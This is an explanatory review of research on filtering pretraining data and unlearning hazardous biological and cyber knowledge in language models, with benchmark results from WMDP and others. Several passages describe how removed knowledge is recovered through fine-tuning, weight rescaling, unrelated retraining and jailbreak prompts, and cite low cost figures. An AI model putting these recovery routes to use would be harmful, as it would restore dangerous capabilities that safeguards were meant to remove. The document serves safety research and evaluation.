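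Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology, and showed no loss in other subjects. Filtering was also more effective in larger models.

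The best evidence that a capability can come from the retained data is in Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then tested how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196. The filtered models' correlation rose by 0.071, about 36 per cent as much, with no viral proteins in their training data. Some of this gain may have come from close relatives of viral proteins, which this version of the filter left in.

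Filtering is also hard to do well on the huge datasets used to train general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. With filtering, a developer who wants one version of a model for the public and another for vetted researchers also has to pretrain twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a method that needs only one training run. The method concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a removable part of the model, and removing that part leaves a model with abilities close to those of a filtered one.

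### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, so it also matters how much training would restore the missing knowledge. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what safeguards added after training can withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, which is one of those safeguards.

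However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of what the models were originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. For their largest protein model, restoring its ability to predict viral sequences cost between $47 and $79. Both figures apply only if the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that data may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That argument is stronger for scarce or secret knowledge than for knowledge in published papers, which an attacker only has to collect.

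Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents over RMU, a method that edits an already trained model. Restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token filtering. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result itself in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that making a model completely independent of the excluded data cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

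### Removing information and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing the influence of training data and suppressing unwanted outputs. Suppression leaves the data's influence in the weights, so it would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal. After removal, a model can still produce unwanted outputs, because it can generalise from other data and users can put the missing information in their prompts. Harm also depends on the user, who may need only one innocuous detail to complete a dangerous plan. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

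In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. This weakness matters most for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could also find the information directly.

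Drawing a workable boundary around the data looks more feasible than Bogen and colleagues' argument suggests, since filtering with a crude list of keywords was enough to bring the WMDP-Bio score down to chance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work for propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. The WMDP-Bio result is a partial answer at best, because the test measures factual knowledge and not the ability to combine ordinary chemistry or biology into something dangerous.

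Bogen and colleagues also see a conflict between the two goals, because a system may need to know about something to block it. Rathi and Radford found an exception. When they trained models to refuse health questions, the one whose training data had medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. They suggest that the filtered model only had to recognise that the topic was unfamiliar.

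Removing a capability can also conflict with deleting data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also used gradient ascent during pretraining to make the model worse at medicine. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. But gradient ascent uses the unwanted text, so the model depends on that text and would fail a test of deletion. The model trained with filtering alone never saw the text and would pass, even though it is easier to teach medicine.

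## Whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from language models

Filtering only helps before a model is trained. A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model has to retrain it or edit its weights, and researchers have mostly tried editing. The editing methods described here have no certificates, so the evidence for them comes from tests of the edited models.

### A test and a method

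*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the full test that includes WMDP-Bio. The test originally had 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports fewer questions, with about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

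Li and colleagues asked models about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, because questions about how to build a weapon would help an attacker. A model that fails these questions probably lacks what a weapon-maker would need, though passing them doesn't show that a model can combine the facts into a working plan. As a check, the researchers also tested models on 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

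The method is now known as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. RMU fine-tunes a few of the layers to reduce

‖activations on hazardous text − random target‖² + α × ‖activations on ordinary text − original activations‖²

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, so the later layers receive little usable information about subjects such as pathogens. The second term keeps the activations on Wikipedia articles close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. In an early version, called CUT, the direction came from comparing prompts that described a novice with prompts that described an expert. The hazardous text comes from biology papers and code repositories, and the method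 never trains on the test questions.

CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and its cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. The larger Yi-34B fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent in biology and from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent on MMLU.

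Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer had not succeeded after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. They concluded that the method did more than mask the information, but the prompt search covered only two questions.

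### What a low score leaves open

RMU has no reference model of the kind a certificate requires. Its hazardous text is a curated sample of a topic, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this kind of unlearning the sample need not match any part of the model's training data. It is therefore unclear which retrained model the result should resemble, and there is no ε to describe how closely it does. RMU also works without the retained data, which is close to the setting in which Radić and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee unlearning in general.

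A certificate would also apply after further training. If two models are statistically close, they remain at least as close after someone trains both in the same way. So if the reference model rarely regains some knowledge within 1,000 training steps, the unlearned model rarely does either. Zhang and colleagues derive a related guarantee that limits how much knowledge small changes to the weights can recover after certified unlearning. A WMDP score of 29 per cent gives no such guarantee, because it only measures how the model answered those questions, in that format and with those weights.

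Unlearning is shallow when it suppresses knowledge that is still present in the weights. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), use an example to define "present" precisely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had given that date. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should have the same distribution in both cases, which means the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. If the weights would differ in a predictable way, they still contain the answer, even if the model gets the question wrong. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

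### What relearning brings back

A relearning test trains the model further and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. However, the model may simply be learning the facts again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned facts into two groups that give no clues about each other, then trained the model on one group and tested it on the other. For example, a model can't infer when a particular treaty was signed from the dates of a hundred battles. If dates left out of the retraining return too, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

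They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, limiting each to a 5 per cent loss of accuracy on other knowledge. The facts to be unlearned were dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. In each run, they trained the unlearned model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training.

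That ratio counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 70 per cent, a model with none of the knowledge left would score 25 per cent by guessing, which counts as a recovery of 36 per cent. The 88 per cent recovery is still far above that. Much of the knowledge about dates came back even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the knowledge the model should have kept fell to 25 per cent.

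The result was different for recently taught facts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented people with random birthdays, then applied the unlearning methods to those facts. For two of the three methods, recovery was below 35 per cent, which may be little better than guessing. Tests that use recently taught facts can therefore make a method look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

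If a fact returns without being retaught, it was still in the weights. A fact that doesn't return may also still be there, hidden in a way the training didn't undo, so the test can't prove removal. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't easily be used for a skill such as programming.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that may explain RMU's weakness. According to that analysis, much of RMU's effect comes from noise that enters the activations when the model detects a hazardous context, so the knowledge would remain in the model.

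Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover its biology knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with its weights or activations. The table gives WMDP biology scores in per cent for four of the methods. The last column gives scores out of 10 on a conversation test.

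| Model | Before attack | Strongest prompt attack | Strongest tampering | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* models, which were trained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps. Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so this test separates recovering old knowledge from learning new knowledge less cleanly than Deeb and Roger's does. But a model seems unlikely to learn that much biology in 16 steps.

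An unlearned model can relearn hazardous knowledge without training on text about the hazardous topic. In work by Łucki and colleagues, described in the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that target knowledge returned in most unlearned models after harmless retraining. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unrelated text restores knowledge more slowly than the forget set does.

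### Erased concepts in image generators

Sekhari, the first author of the 2021 theorem, also worked on *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024), which studied the same problem in image generators. The researchers used seven methods to make Stable Diffusion, an open image model, forget 100 celebrities. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities, as an ordinary developer might to improve it.

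After an image model unlearned certain celebrities through a method called ESD, a face classifier recognised them in 14 per cent of the images meant to show them. After the model was fine-tuned on new pictures, none of which showed those celebrities, the figure rose to 95 per cent. It rose from zero to 69 per cent for EraseDiff and from 4 to 39 per cent for MACE. The model must therefore have kept most of what it needed to draw the celebrities.

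One method, UCE, held up much better, with a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. It was also stable on violent and other unsafe images, with 65 per cent of its images unsafe before the fine-tuning and 67 per cent afterwards, but it had removed little of this content to begin with. UCE was also one of four methods that sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

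Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified linear model to find out why unlearned concepts return. Some return is inevitable if fine-tuning moves the parameters even slightly in the directions that unlearning changed. The return can be large where the loss has little curvature, because a small slope then produces a big change in the parameters. Low curvature also weakens the error bound in the 2021 theorem.

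### Methods built to withstand further training

Several groups have designed unlearning methods to resist relearning. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text, and TAR trains the model against simulated tampering. RepNoise did little better than ordinary methods in Che and colleagues' comparison, and Deeb and Roger overcame it after trying a wider range of training settings. TAR held the biology score to 36 per cent, the best result of the eight methods compared, but the model often had trouble writing fluently. Deeb and Roger add that TAR's developers had shown it was vulnerable to a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

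Another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights where small changes make little difference to the model's behaviour. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that it can match TAR's robustness with less computation. But Lee and colleagues found that both SAM and RepNoise did much worse under stronger relearning.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model unlearned with the paper's new method stayed at about 26 per cent on the WMDP biology test after three passes of relearning, while a model unlearned with a standard method rose from 26 to 51 per cent. The experiment varied the number of passes and examples. RepNoise failed under a wider search, which is a reason to test the new method against more varied attacks before relying on it.

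Lee and colleagues instead used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. They first tested an ideal case, with one small model that had learned English and Korean and a second that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were nearly identical. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

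A model can behave almost exactly like one that was never trained on the data while its weights still contain the knowledge. This doesn't undermine certified unlearning, because a certificate covers the distribution of the model's parameters as well as its outputs.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO. It damages an unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding noise, then repairs it by distillation. More damage makes the model more resistant but requires more repair. In small experiments on language and arithmetic, the strongest setting was as robust as training on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Koloskova and colleagues' certified method similarly shrinks the weights, adds noise and retrains,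 but it needs far more noise to support a proof, which UNDO lacks.

UNDO was less impressive on WMDP. It made Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn across seven attack scenarios, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original pretraining data.

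A developer can make a model more resistant to relearning by acting earlier. Glarou and Jaggi used gradient ascent during pretraining, and their 1-billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. A model trained on filtered data needed 0.10 million, and adding RMU raised this only to 0.15 million. The advantage of their method over filtering grew with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

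These comparisons all rely on the speed of relearning, which is an unreliable measure of what a model has kept. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs. The filtered model then reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on the attacker's training questions, compared with 58.5 without rescaling and 68.9 for the unfiltered model. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the hazardous text.

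Rosati and colleagues infer that filtering may give little or no protection once an attacker can choose the scaling. I think their held-out results support a weaker conclusion.

Rescaling raised the filtered model's score on questions outside the attacker's training set from 45.3 to 54.0 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for the unfiltered model. This closed more than half of the gap, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain because there were only three runs per model.

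### Keeping the weights private

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for developers who keep their models' weights private and let people use the models over the internet. They wrote in 2024 that the primary safeguard was training models to refuse harmful requests. Users can get around refusals with carefully designed prompts, known as jailbreaks, but these are of little use if the model can't supply the knowledge. The developer could still give the original model to approved virologists and security researchers.

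Suppression may be enough when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders then cannot alter them unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the strongest prompt attack raised the biology score of a model treated with RMU only from 26 to 34 per cent. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports a similar rise on Zephyr-7B, from 31.7 to 36.4 per cent. Other methods did much worse. For example, simNPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score to 26.1 per cent, but jailbreaks raised it to 60.1.

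Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require complete removal, but they worry that resistance to prompts is hard to measure. They cite a study in which people jailbroke RMU models by hand after many automated attacks had failed. Che and colleagues suggest using fine-tuning attacks as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, since fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much knowledge as prompt attacks do.

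Unlearning can also damage legitimate knowledge, which is a problem even if the developer protects the weights well. Li and colleagues found that CUT preserved performance in college biology but greatly reduced it in virology and computer security. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

Diamant and colleagues measured this damage with 100 safe questions in each field, on topics close to the hazardous ones. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 98 to 47 per cent, while its MMLU score fell by only about 1 point. On Llama-3-8B, RMU resisted jailbreaks best of the five methods tested, but the score on safe biology questions fell from 100 to 26 per cent, close to guessing. A language model wrote the questions, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity set, but errors in the questions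 would not easily explain such a large drop.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is hard to remove hazardous knowledge without losing useful abilities when the same knowledge has harmful and beneficial uses. A model may also rebuild a removed capability from what remains, for example by working out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Removing more knowledge to prevent this can create new risks, because a model that has lost knowledge of security vulnerabilities may fail to detect them in the code it writes. Giving experts access to the original model would not help everyone else who relies on the altered model's code.
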